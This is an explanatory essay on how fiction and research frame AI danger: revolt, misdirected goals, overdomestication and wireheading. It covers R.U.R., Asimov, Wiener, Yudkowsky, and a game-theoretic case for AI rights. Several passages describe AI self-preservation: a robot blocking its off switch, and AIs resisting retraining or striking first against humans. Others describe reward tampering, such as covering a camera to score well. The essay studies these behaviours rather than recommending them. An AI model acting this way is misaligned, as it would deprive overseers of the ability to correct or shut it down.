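# Rebellion, domestication and wireheading: how stories about dangerous machines entered AI risk arguments

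## Four accounts of how machines could endanger people

The oldest known story about intelligent machines is in Homer's *Iliad*, where golden attendants with minds and voices faithfully serve the god Hephaestus, according to *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, the Royal Society's 2018 report on four workshops about how people imagine artificial intelligence. Stories in which machines threaten humanity as a whole came much later. In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines might one day keep people as people keep horses and dogs. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", manufactured workers destroy their makers.

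AI safety, the research field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, took shape around 2000. Its early writers adopted parts of these stories and rejected others, especially the idea that a dangerous machine must be resentful. Four accounts of the danger recur in the fiction and the research: machines revolt, machines pursue a badly specified goal, machines make people dependent on them, or pleasure and reward crowd out every other aim.

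### Framings and threat models

Each of these is a framing, an account of a danger that specifies who acts and why, what people lose, and what would prevent it. A framing can leave the mechanism vague, and most stories do. A threat model is stricter. The term comes from computer security, and in AI safety it means a researcher's explicit account of how a harm would happen, used to decide what to guard against.

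Many novels and essays warn that people will come to depend on machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how a civilisation with advanced AI could fail, makes that worry easier to check by distinguishing dependence from permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change how AI is used, and have no realistic means of regaining it. The analysis measures these two conditions separately. $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$ runs from 0 to 1 and represents how much influence people have at time $t$, while $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is the estimated conditional probability that permanent loss does not happen. A society with a low $H$ and a high $Q$ has given up much of its influence but could still take it back.

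### One kitchen robot

*AIs could become reward junkies*, an essay The Next Web republished from The Conversation, describes a robot that has to keep a kitchen clean. The owner wants the robot to adapt without supervision, and so tries to encode the goal of cleaning instead of a fixed list of motions.

In the revolt framing, the robot scrubs for some years and comes to hate it. It wants to be free, and one night it locks its owners out. More generally, this is the view that machines made to serve will come to resent or reject servitude and turn on their makers. The essay offers a reason why most people probably think of malevolent machines first: they anthropomorphize. Anthropomorphism means attributing human motives or feelings to something without evidence that it has them. (The definition leaves room for a machine that really does resent its work. Someone would have to show it.)

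In the misdirected-goal framing, the robot needs no feelings. The owners asked for a clean kitchen, and people who cook make crumbs, so the robot locks the kitchen. When an owner reaches for the off switch, the robot blocks the way, because it can't clean when it is off. Researchers call staying in operation an instrumental goal, meaning one that an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other aim. Gaining resources is another. The robot does harm because the goal it pursues leaves out other things that matter to its owners. An onlooker could easily mistake this robot for the resentful one, since both lock a door against their owners. But an apology and some days off might placate the resentful robot, and they wouldn't change what this one does.

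Now suppose the robot has no faults. It cleans well, then learns to cook, takes over the shopping, and plans the meals and the evenings around them. Everyone is pleased. Fifteen years later, nobody in the house can make soup or quite remembers how to change the menu, and no one could say when that happened. This is overdomestication, in which people become so dependent on machines, or so managed by them, that they lose abilities and the power to choose.

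Wireheading means obtaining the signal of success or pleasure directly instead of achieving what the signal stands for. Suppose a household robot earns points when a camera detects little dirt in the kitchen. By hanging a cloth over the lens, the robot can get a perfect score while the kitchen stays filthy. The term alludes to wires in the brain, like those James Olds and Peter Milner used in the 1950s to let rats stimulate themselves. Humans could wirehead too, and *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* treats this as a danger to whole societies. A household robot could cause it by giving its owners a pleasure so immediate that they lose interest in food, the kitchen and eventually each other.

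| Framing | Who acts | From what motive | What people lose | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Machines made to serve | Resentment, or a wish for freedom | Rule over the machines, perhaps their lives | Machines that cannot resent or disobey; or decent treatment of machines that can |
| Misdirected goals | A machine doing what its goal specifies | The goal itself, plus instrumental goals such as staying in operation | Whatever the goal left out, up to everything | Better-specified goals; a machine that lets people correct it or switch it off |
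| Overdomestication | Mostly people, through many small choices; also whoever runs the machines | Convenience; the machine may have no motive or a kind one | Skills, and the power to choose | Keeping skills in use; institutions through which people can object and take decisions back |
| Wireheading | A machine, or a person | The reward or pleasure itself | In a machine, the work it was for; in a person, every other aim | Signals that a machine cannot tamper with; limits on the supply of direct pleasure |

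The safeguards in the last column cannot replace one another, and some conflict. A robot that cannot disobey will never revolt, but it is also the robot a family will depend on most. Sealing the camera stops the trick with the cloth but does not fix a goal that leaves out the people who cook. The framings can also combine. If the robot blocks the off switch to keep the cloth in place, it is both wireheading and pursuing an instrumental goal.

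### Why the choice of framing matters

A person who has only one framing in mind will judge the whole danger by it. Butterick, in *Domination*, quotes a US congressman who argued for light regulation of AI. He granted that AI could do considerable harm, but said that the harms did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world". This is a reasonable remark about the revolt framing, but it supports light regulation only if the other framings give no reason for heavier regulation, which the remark does not address.

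The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that people worried about extinction overlook a likelier outcome, in which helpful collaboration with AI turns into "human dependency and domestication". The remedies it attributes to the safety movement include shutting down large computing clusters, nationalising the most advanced models and placing government auditors inside AI companies. Even if that outcome is not the likelier one, an auditor who looks only for models that might attack people would miss a model that makes people dependent by helping them.

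It is harder to say how strongly framings affect policy. In the Institute for Law & AI's literature review *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas distinguishes five stages at which metaphors for AI play a part, beginning with technological innovation. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports his view that metaphors could determine the shape of AI policy. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) argues that a metaphor highlights some features of a thing and hides others, so it affects which risks people guard against. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a survey experiment in seven countries and found strong support for regulation in all of them. They also note that researchers know surprisingly little about how people's perceptions of AI risk shape the kind of regulation they want.

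### Two senses of "domestication"

The Mercatus essay compares the future of people with the past of wolves, which humans turned into loyal companions, and treats this domestication as the harm. The philosopher Maarten Boudry instead proposes domesticating machines as a safeguard. In a talk that the Lifeboat Foundation summarises, he suggests that people might shape AI systems as they bred dogs, selecting for helpfulness and against aggression. He warns that systems left to blind evolution could "go feral" and become very dangerous.

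Butler already had the harm in mind when he wrote of a "state of domestication under the beneficent rule of the machines", in a passage that The Marginalian (2022) reprints. Recent writers tend to say "pet". Jones (2026) uses the word in the title of a public lecture, *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, and Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a pet allowed to roam the house is free only as long as its owner permits it, however kind the owner is.

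Biologists use the word more narrowly than either. *On human self-domestication, psychiatry, and eugenics* defines domestication as a goal-directed process in which humans replace natural selection with artificial selection to fit a species to their needs; it has made animals tamer and less aggressive. Training an AI system for helpfulness resembles this fairly closely, since somebody selects with a purpose. The family that forgot how to cook does not fit the definition, because nobody bred them, the change took one generation, and perhaps nobody intended it. Media scholars use "domestication theory" to describe how people adopt a technology, fitting it into their daily lives and changing its meaning as they do so, with no implication of loss. *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark* applies this theory to Chinese women's romances with AI companions.

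"Overdomestication", then, is a descriptive label and not an established technical term. Researchers divide what it covers among several names:

- *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and classification of AI risks, has one category for overreliance and unsafe use and another for loss of human agency and autonomy.
- *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "enfeeblement" for the gradual erosion of human capabilities and agency through overdependence on AI.
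- *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives its name to the loss of human influence through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, with no single seizure of power.

People can lose skills and power separately. A town full of excellent cooks might have no say over what its machines grow, while someone who cannot cook might still vote, sue and switch the robot off. A single label for both losses makes it easier to compare these worries with the fear of a machine revolt, but evidence that people have lost skills does not by itself show that they have lost power.

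### Cave and Dihal's hopes and fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, researchers at the University of Cambridge, published a much broader study in 2019, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, based on a survey of 300 fictional and non-fictional works. According to Baker's *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (2024), the works date from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries and include the 35 highest-grossing robot films, older fiction that is still in print or considered classic, and non-fiction such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

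Cave and Dihal identified four hopes for AI, each paired with a fear. People hope that AI will let them live much longer (immortality), and fear that they will lose their identity, becoming more machine than human (inhumanity). They hope for a life free of work (ease), and fear that nobody will need them (obsolescence). They hope that machines will fulfil their desires (gratification), and fear that they will then prefer machines to each other (alienation). They also hope for power over others (dominance), and fear that the machines that give them this power will turn on them (uprising).

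Control links each hope to its fear. The same machine is a blessing while people control it and a threat once they do not, or think they do not. Similarly, participants in the Royal Society's workshops repeatedly said that perceived control decides whether people see AI as good or bad, and an analysis of a dataset of more than 100,000 film subtitles identified control, or its loss, as a recurring motif in films about AI. Cave and Dihal add that the hopes are inherently unstable, because "the conditions required to fulfil each hope also make a dystopian future possible". *Scary Robots*, a later survey of the British public by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, quotes this line. In a lecture summary, Dihal explains that the imagined machines need humanlike qualities to do what people hope for, and that these qualities also give them the autonomy to refuse.

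The "uprising" category closely matches the revolt framing, in which a machine chooses not to serve. Misdirected goals have no category of their own. The kitchen robot that blocks its off switch is still trying as hard as it can to serve. It could still be classed under uprising, because the wording that Cave and colleagues used for uprising in their survey, that AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us", doesn't specify a motive. The corpus included *Superintelligence*, a book largely about machines with misdirected goals, so the gap probably comes from how Cave and Dihal chose their categories. They classify people's hopes and fears, and someone locked out of the kitchen fears the same thing whatever the robot's motive.

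Overdomestication falls between two categories. Cave and colleagues meant obsolescence to refer mainly to jobs, but their survey described it as becoming "over reliant on machines" and no longer needing humans in jobs, relationships or socialising. They acknowledge that this wording combined obsolescence and alienation by oversight. Even the broader wording misses the difference between an obsolete person, whom machines no longer need, and an overdomesticated one, who cannot manage without them. Gratification and alienation cover part of the human version of wireheading, but they describe only the loss of other people, whereas wireheading threatens every aim a person has. The robot with the cloth over the lens does not appear in the scheme, perhaps because it would not work well as a villain in a story.

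One of the four fears also has no match among the four framings. Inhumanity is the fear that a person could replace so much of their body that little of the person is left, whereas the framings all concern what machines do or what people do with them. The fears also overlap heavily in use. Baker finds all four in *The Matrix* and again in *Minority Report*, a film about predictive policing, so they are more useful for listing a story's themes than for distinguishing rival explanations of a danger. Cave and colleagues also note that the scheme derives from Anglophone Western portrayals, and that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend. Gratification may not be tied to the same fear there.

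## The servant that revolts

The characters in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* disagree about why the robots revolt, and several of their explanations don't involve hatred. People usually remember the play as one in which robots destroy humanity because they hate serving it, which is roughly the plot.

### The plot of *R.U.R.*

Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* opened in Prague in January 1921. The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs performed, as John Jordan explains in The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*. Čapek credited his brother Josef with coining it. The 1923 English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair opens with a synopsis that translates "robot" as "worker", which loses the sense of compulsion. In the play, the Rossum company's factory mixes the robots from an artificial living substance, not metal,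 in troughs that hold the ingredients for a thousand robots at a time.

An engineer, young Rossum, designed the robots to be cheap. He left out everything in the human body that does not help with work, including pleasure, most pain and any interest in staying alive. When a visitor, Helena Glory, refuses to believe that the secretary Sulla is a robot, the general manager, Harry Domin, offers to have Sulla cut open to prove it, and Sulla does not object. A robot sells for $150, replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food. Domin expects that within ten years goods will cost almost nothing and nobody will have to work.

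Now and then a robot throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp", attribute it to a mechanical flaw and send the robot to the stamping mill to be destroyed. Helena thinks it may be a kind of revolt, and at this stage nobody in the play can tell who is right.

Helena has come on behalf of a Humanity League that wants to liberate the robots. She marries Domin, and some years later she persuades Dr Gall, who runs the experimental department, to make the robots more human. She hopes they will then understand people better and not hate them. Gall alters a few hundred without telling his colleagues, mainly changing what he calls their "irritability".

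One of the altered robots, Radius, works in the library. He smashes some statues and refuses to work, saying, "I don't want a master." Helena offers to put him in charge of other robots, but he wants to be master over people. Gall then tests whether Radius has feelings, which is unusual for a character in this kind of story. He sticks a needle into Radius's hand and listens to his heart, which flutters with fear when Gall tells him that the stamping mill will be terribly painful and calms down when Gall tells him that he will be spared. Gall doubts that Radius is still a robot at all. Because of this test, the charge of anthropomorphism doesn't work against Radius. Helena saves him from the mill, and he goes on to lead the robots who besiege the factory. In their leaflets, the rebels order robots everywhere to kill all humans, spare the factories and railways, and then go back to work.

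By this time humanity is already dying out. A newspaper reports another week without a single recorded birth. Gall explains that making so many robots has made people superfluous. The universities, expecting extinction, petition for limits on production. The company's shareholders refuse, governments want more robots for their armies, and manufacturers order as many as they can get. Nobody dares to demand a complete stop, because it is "more convenient" to let robots do the work. This is a very pure form of overdomestication, in which people have lost both the ability to have children and the power to reverse the choice that caused the loss. Čapek gives no biological reason why idle people should become infertile, so this part works as a fable rather than a forecast. Even if every robot had stayed loyal, the last humans would still have died, though later and more comfortably. Jordan also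 reads the humans as doomed before Radius does anything.

During the siege the managers argue over who is to blame. Gall blames his alterations. Busman, who runs the business side, works out that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones and decides that the alterations made no difference. He blames the number of robots, which was set by demand. Gall could still be partly right, since a few hundred leaders may be enough when millions of others follow orders so well. Gall also blames the governments that taught robots to fight. When American workers rioted and smashed robots, people armed the robots against them. Robot soldiers later killed more than 700,000 citizens in an occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders and long before any robots rebelled.

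The managers can still bargain with old Rossum's manuscript, because the robots last about twenty years at best, cannot have children, and cannot make more robots without it. Busman proposes to exchange the manuscript for safe passage and then, once at sea, to blow up the factory with the manuscript in it. Domin insists on an honest sale. The others vote to sell, and then learn that Helena burned the manuscript that morning, hoping to end robot production so that children would be born again.

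The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. A year later they offer him the earth in exchange for a formula he never knew. By then they have dug up a billion tons of coal and kept nine million spindles running, and they have no room left for what they have made. At the end two of the altered robots fall in love, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

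### Workers and slaves

Early audiences readily recognised the robots as workers. *Why Do Robots Rebel?* (Higbie, 2012) places the play in the context of the period's strikes and the Bolshevik Revolution. Labour writers usually identified with the robots to some degree, while mainstream reviewers sided with the humans. Both groups were also arguing about whether new management methods in real factories turned workers into machines who could no longer act as citizens.

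During the 1920s and 1930s, robots in pictures became mostly mechanical. As people worried more about mass unemployment, the robot, which had represented the worker, came to represent the machine that takes the worker's job. This change removed the grievance from the story, because striking workers have demands that an employer can meet and a machine has none. In more recent films, as Higbie observes, work is at most a background detail, and shootouts have taken its place.

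Čapek was not entirely happy with the play's reception. When George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton joined a public discussion of it in London, he replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. He also told the *Saturday Review* that the product of the human brain had "escaped the control of human hands". By his account, the play is about people losing control of what they make, and revolt is one way this can happen.

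Kanta Dihal's chapter *Enslaved Minds* (2020) interprets fictional robot uprisings as slave revolts, in which the makers deny that the machines are persons to justify owning them. Domin fits this reading closely. When Helena objects to having Sulla killed, he answers that "you can't kill machines". The most general form of the revolt framing is Dihal's point that the humanlike abilities which make an imagined servant useful also let it refuse.

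An essay in The Conversation finds the same relationship in advertising. One 1950s advertisement promised American families that slavery would be back by 1965, with robots as the slaves. The essay argues that people regard servitude as incompatible with having a mind, so when companies promise machines both more intelligent and more servile, the public expects a rebellion. This is a good explanation of why people fear revolt, whether or not any machine ever rebels.

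The historical comparison partly supports the framing, since human slaves did revolt, sometimes successfully, and owners who described them as naturally content were wrong. But slaves' wishes did not come from their owners, whereas a machine's wishes, if it has any, come from how people built and trained it. This is why some writers think the whole problem is avoidable. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people should not build robots to which they would owe anything. On this view, young Rossum was right in *R.U.R.* and Gall made the mistake.

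### Asimov's obedient robots

Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories in 1940, was tired of plots in which the robot destroys its maker. He named the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's novel about a scientist whose creature turns on him. In Asimov's stories, this fear leads governments to ban most robots from Earth. Asimov thought the fear was unreasonable because he expected manufacturers to build safeguards into robots, just as people put handles on knives and insulation on electric wires.

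The precautions are his Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in the story *Runaround* (1942):

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

In *R.U.R.*, an altered robot fears the stamping mill and will kill to avoid it. An Asimov robot also protects itself, but its laws rank obedience above self-preservation, so it would walk into the mill if ordered to. The First Law, which protects people, ranks above both. If switching a robot off would leave a person in danger, the robot has grounds to refuse, and it acts on its own estimate of the danger.

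The Laws make the robot safe but leave it a servant, and Asimov was aware of what this implied. In *Little Lost Robot* (1947), engineers at a space station weaken the First Law in a few robots, because ordinary ones keep dragging staff away from harmless doses of radiation. An irritated researcher tells one of the altered robots to get lost, and it hides among 62 others that look identical. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin is alarmed because she believes that all normal life resents domination, especially by an inferior, that robots are in many ways superior to people, and that only the First Law keeps them slavish. The slight change to that law is enough to bring back the old plot of revolt, and the robot eventually attacks her. Asimov's best-known expert thus accepts the main premise of the revolt framing, that an intelligent servant will come to resent its position, and relies on a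 restraint to keep it from acting on that resentment.

In most of the other stories, the trouble has nothing to do with resentment. In *Runaround*, a robot on Mercury gets a casual order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. At a certain distance from the pool, its duty to obey exactly balances its unusually strong drive to protect itself, so it circles the pool. The robot is doing what its designers specified, and the two men who need the selenium may die as a result.

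### Wiener's argument about slaves

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described a version of the revolt framing that does not involve a rebellious mind. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which adapts a lecture from December 1959, contains the often-quoted sentence "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." The sentence appears under the heading "Man and Slave".

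Wiener grants that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but he argues that it is also self-contradictory. An owner wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and subservient. His example is a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman. The philosopher, Wiener writes, must often have "dominated the actions of his master rather than obeyed his wishes".

The argument holds even if the Greek is devoted to his owner. Suppose the Roman asks whether to buy a certain ship. The Greek advises against it, and the Roman, who cannot judge ships, doesn't buy. After a few hundred such decisions the Greek is running the estate, though he has never disobeyed. If he died, the Roman would not know how to manage the estate himself.

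The rest of the article explains how this could happen with machines. Wiener describes programs that played checkers and adjusted their own strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this they could beat the people who had programmed them, and he concludes that they had escaped their makers' "completely effective control". That sounds dramatic for checkers. What he means is that the programmer no longer understands many of the steps by which the machine reaches its moves, and may come to understand them only after the game is over. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

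- People use a machine because it does something faster or better than they can.
- The better it does this, the less they can follow what it is doing while it is doing it.
- People who cannot follow what a machine is doing don't know when to step in.
- So a working off switch is not enough for control. They also need to know, in time, that they should use it.

Wiener compares this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the patient cannot sense where his limbs are and so falls over.

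The most obvious weakness is the word "complete". Few owners need complete intelligence or complete subservience, and a machine may be obedient enough to be very useful without having either. Someone could also reply that intelligence concerns means and subservience concerns ends, so a machine might be brilliant at finding means and still want only what its owner wants. (Nick Bostrom later imagined such a willing servant, and Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the idea that AI would rebel at all.) Wiener seems to have anticipated this second objection. His next examples are a magic broom that nearly drowns the boy who set it to fetch water and a bottle factory that bankrupts its owner by making as many bottles as it can. Neither has any aim of its own. He warns that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure they gave it "the purpose which we really desire".

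The article begins with a slave who ends up in charge and finishes with a machine that does what it was told. Wiener treats both as a single problem of control. Resentment would make that problem worse but does not cause it.

### Reasons to strike first

In Wiener's argument, people lose control of machines without a conflict. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain why a conflict might occur. They consider AI systems that have somewhat different goals from people, can anticipate what people will do, and are powerful enough to have some chance of evading human control but not enough to be sure of winning. These systems do not have to be conscious or evil, or hate anyone.

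Under present law such a system is property. Its owner may delete or retrain it at will, and has a commercial reason to do so. If a system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, a replacement with an overlap of 80% is worth much more to the company. The system can work this out, and it has the same reason to resist as the kitchen robot that blocks its off switch. Since police and governments would take the owner's side, the system also has a reason to treat people in general as opponents. Replacing it therefore exposes everyone to the risk of retaliation for the company's benefit.

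Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each can attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them totally, and AIs attack by doing anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. In each cell below, the humans' payoff comes first.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
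| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If the humans expect the AI to attack, they get 1000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If they expect it to be peaceful, they get 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring it. Attacking is better for them either way, and the AI faces the same payoffs. So both attack and get 1000 each, when they could have had 3000 each by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by turning on the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse than if neither had.

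The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order rests on several assumptions. A successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used. Fighting destroys some of what there is to win, and two attacks destroy more than one. Attacking is also better than having to defend. Since a half-finished attack invites revenge, Salib and Goldstein assume that whoever attacks will try to disable the other side permanently. This is a large assumption about human attacks because it puts a routine software update in the same category as all-out war, though the two might not differ much for a system that is about to lose its goals.

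Threats of punishment do not help, because the AI already expects deletion and has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to be shut down would often fail too, although it looks more promising, and the table suggests why. Such a right mostly moves value from one side to the other. Each side must get more than 5000 from peace to have no temptation to attack. That requires more than 10,000 in total, but peace is worth only 6000, so at least one side gains by attacking however people divide it. The AI would also have little reason to believe that people would keep honouring the right as AI systems became more capable.

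Trade can increase the total available to humans and AIs. Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for basic wrongs, as corporations can. An AI could then trade a cancer treatment for computing time and use that time to pursue its own goal. A single contract forbidding war between humans and AIs wouldn't work, since nobody would be left to enforce it if war broke out, but many small contracts would give both sides future gains that they'd lose by fighting.

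A small addition to the table shows how much this future has to be worth. Let $V$ be the value to each side of all later trade, which it gets only if neither side attacks. Peace now pays $3000 + V$, and attacking a peaceful opponent still pays 5000. The temptation disappears once $V$ is greater than 2000. The fear does not, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If $p$ is the probability that the other side stays peaceful, then staying peaceful is the better choice when

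$$p\,(3000 + V) > 5000\,p + 1000\,(1 - p), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{1000}{V - 1000}.$$

With $V = 3000$, each side must think peace more likely than not, but with $V = 11{,}000$, a 10% chance of peace is enough to justify the risk. Trade on this scale would let two rather suspicious parties keep the peace, though it would not guarantee it.

So a great deal depends on whether $V$ stays large, and it may not if an AI can eventually do everything better than people can. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the economic principle that a party can gain by trading even with someone who is worse at everything. An AI whose time is extremely valuable would do better to pay people for the less valuable tasks than to spend its own time on them. Comparative advantage does show that an AI gains more by trading with people than by leaving them alone, but not that it gains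 more than it would by taking their land and power stations and using those to run more copies of itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful system might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them, and their proposal is for the period before that.

*R.U.R.* contains a small version of the same bargain. The robots need the formula, the humans need a ship, and both would gain from an exchange. But Busman intends to cheat, so the robots would have been right not to trust him. They also start their attack before they know how badly they need the formula. Courts and a long record of kept contracts are meant to deal with the problem of cheating. The robots' ignorance is a harder problem, since a party that doesn't know what peace is worth to it may start a war it would regret.

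*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the conflict differently. People choose whether to trust an AI or shut it down preemptively, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If fighting would leave the AI worse off than cooperating, trust and cooperation can be a stable outcome even without special rights. Otherwise, conflict is the only stable outcome. In this model, people lose by shutting down a cooperative AI because they lose its work, whereas in Salib and Goldstein's table they gain 2000. Salib and Goldstein's assumption seems closer to how AI companies behave now, since a company that has a better model retires the old one, however helpful it was.

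*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) is less hopeful about trust. Even developers cannot tell what their AI systems value, and the systems have no reason to believe that people are looking after their welfare and no recourse when people break a promise. Once AI surpasses human abilities, people could no longer enforce a cooperative arrangement either. Contract rights would address the systems' lack of recourse, but they wouldn't make the systems' values easier to determine.

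### Model welfare and control

Part of this argument became company policy in 2026. On October 8 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards them (Business Standard, October 2026, *Can AI 'feel' pain?*). Anthropic says that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, holds that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models which learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control (TechSpot, December 2026, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*).

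Suleyman's argument doesn't depend on his view of consciousness. A model need not feel anything in order to learn that it has interests, and to act accordingly. If it treats its own continued existence as valuable, a shutdown threatens that as well as whatever task it was doing. Helena's request to Gall is a fair picture of the danger. She wants the robots to be more human out of kindness, and hopes that this will prevent hatred. Gall obliges, and one result is Radius. (The play is no evidence about real models, of course, although stories like it are among the texts on which they train.)

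Salib and Goldstein agree with more of Suleyman's argument than their title suggests. They argue that rights against bad treatment would not by themselves reliably prevent conflict and could make it worse, and they advise even people who care about AI suffering to give it less weight when arguing for rights. They disagree with Suleyman about what would happen if nobody mentioned welfare. In their model, the AI resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from pursuing its goal, and this holds for almost any goal. Silence about welfare would remove one possible motive for resistance, but an AI that had never come across the idea of its own welfare could still resist shutdown in order to finish a spreadsheet.

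Measuring how much that one motive matters would require experiments comparing models that differ only in what their training taught them about their welfare. Suleyman's claim is a prediction about the result. Salib and Goldstein's payoffs are assumptions, and nobody has observed a legal system in which AIs own property.

The better advice probably depends on how strong the AI is. As long as people can reliably switch a system off, giving it reasons to cooperate adds little safety, and teaching it to value its own survival is a risk with no obvious benefit, leaving aside whether people owe it anything. Once a system has a real chance of resisting, threats and silence stop working, and it becomes more important to give it something to lose. Salib and Goldstein consider present systems too weak for real strategic competition, though they mention Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding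 and exploiting security flaws that the company at first judged it too dangerous to release publicly.

Some proposals for AI rights would interfere with control more than others. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI inalienable ownership of the computers it needs to exist and of its own weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what a model does. This would remove the AI's main reason to strike first, but it would also end the owner's freedom to retrain it. If the AI turned out to be dangerous anyway, people would already have given up the simplest remedy. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues for a compromise. Legal systems routinely balance rights against each other, and an authority could shut down even an AI with rights through due process. An AI could then be deleted for dangerous conduct but not because a slightly better model had come out, which would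 give it a reason to behave well. The process would have to be quick, because Wiener's warning about machines that act faster than people can understand them applies to judges too.

The law could in principle let AIs make contracts and own property without anyone telling a model that it can suffer. Corporations already have these rights without being thought to have feelings. This would meet only part of Suleyman's objection, because the incentive depends on the AI knowing that it has something to lose, and an AI that knows this has also learned that some of its interests are worth protecting from people.

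## Harm without resentment

Evolution gave people interests to protect. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) argued that machines would have no such interests unless somebody put them there, and that stories about rebellious AI therefore teach people to worry about the wrong thing. He wrote the work for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His term "Friendly" describes conduct rather than a feeling. A Friendly AI makes plans in the real world, and its actions benefit people and don't harm them.

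### Selfishness as an evolved trait

A person who takes a punch on the nose clenches a fist before thinking about it. Yudkowsky asks what an AI would do. A very young one might decide to stand somewhere else next time. One that knew a little more about people might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it ought to punch itself in the nose every so often. To hit back on purpose, it would first have to work out that the attacker meant to hurt it, that the two of them were like opponents at chess, and that people are slower to hit someone who hits back. Humans can skip this reasoning because evolution supplied the reflex. The general argument runs:

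1. Natural selection acted mainly on individual organisms, so human instincts and emotions revolve around the self.
2. An instinct of this kind is a complicated adaptation with many working parts, and such things don't turn up in source code by accident.
3. People who write an AI have no need to write this one.
4. So an AI will not put itself first unless its makers, or a process much like natural selection, cause it to.

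Such an AI would never have had personal interests, so it would not resemble a saint who has given them up. Yudkowsky agrees with the revolt stories on one point, that keeping a selfish mind enslaved would be "untenable", above all if it could rewrite itself. Asimov's Susan Calvin trusted the First Law to keep such a mind enslaved. Yudkowsky would not have trusted it, but he also thinks the resentment she feared would be missing.

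An AI might still learn that retaliation can be useful. Retaliation would then be a means to some other goal, and the AI would drop it wherever it didn't help. The AI would also have little reason to turn it into an instinct. Brain cells work at about 200 steps a second, so a brain has to prepare its reactions in advance. A processor that runs at two billion steps a second can redo the reasoning each time and lose perhaps 1% of its speed or less. An instinct would also sometimes make the AI retaliate when doing so damaged its own goals.

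An unselfish AI can still be deadly. Yudkowsky imagines one that controls a city's traffic and whose only goal is to reduce congestion. It might start running over pedestrians to speed up traffic. It would do this because it has no concept that running people over is bad, not because it ranks traffic above human life.

### Friendship as a bargain

Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems reasons to keep the peace. Yudkowsky considers a simpler version of the idea, that the only safe way to build AIs is to treat them well so that they will treat people well in return. He accepts this as a tactic but not as a foundation:

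1. Any intelligent agent has a reason to get along with others of roughly its own strength, because they can help or hurt it. This holds for an AI that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake, and even for one that wants to exterminate humanity.
2. The reason lapses once the AI has nothing to gain or fear from people.
3. Human friendship often outlasts its usefulness, but only because evolution favoured people who stick by their friends. An AI would have this kind of loyalty only if programmers built it in.
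4. Building an AI that stays friendly for ever on condition that people were kind to it early on looks no easier than building one that is friendly without conditions.
5. So programmers should aim for friendliness without conditions.

The condition also adds a danger, because an AI that thinks in terms of debts might decide that giving humanity 1% of the galaxy settles what it owes, and keep the rest.

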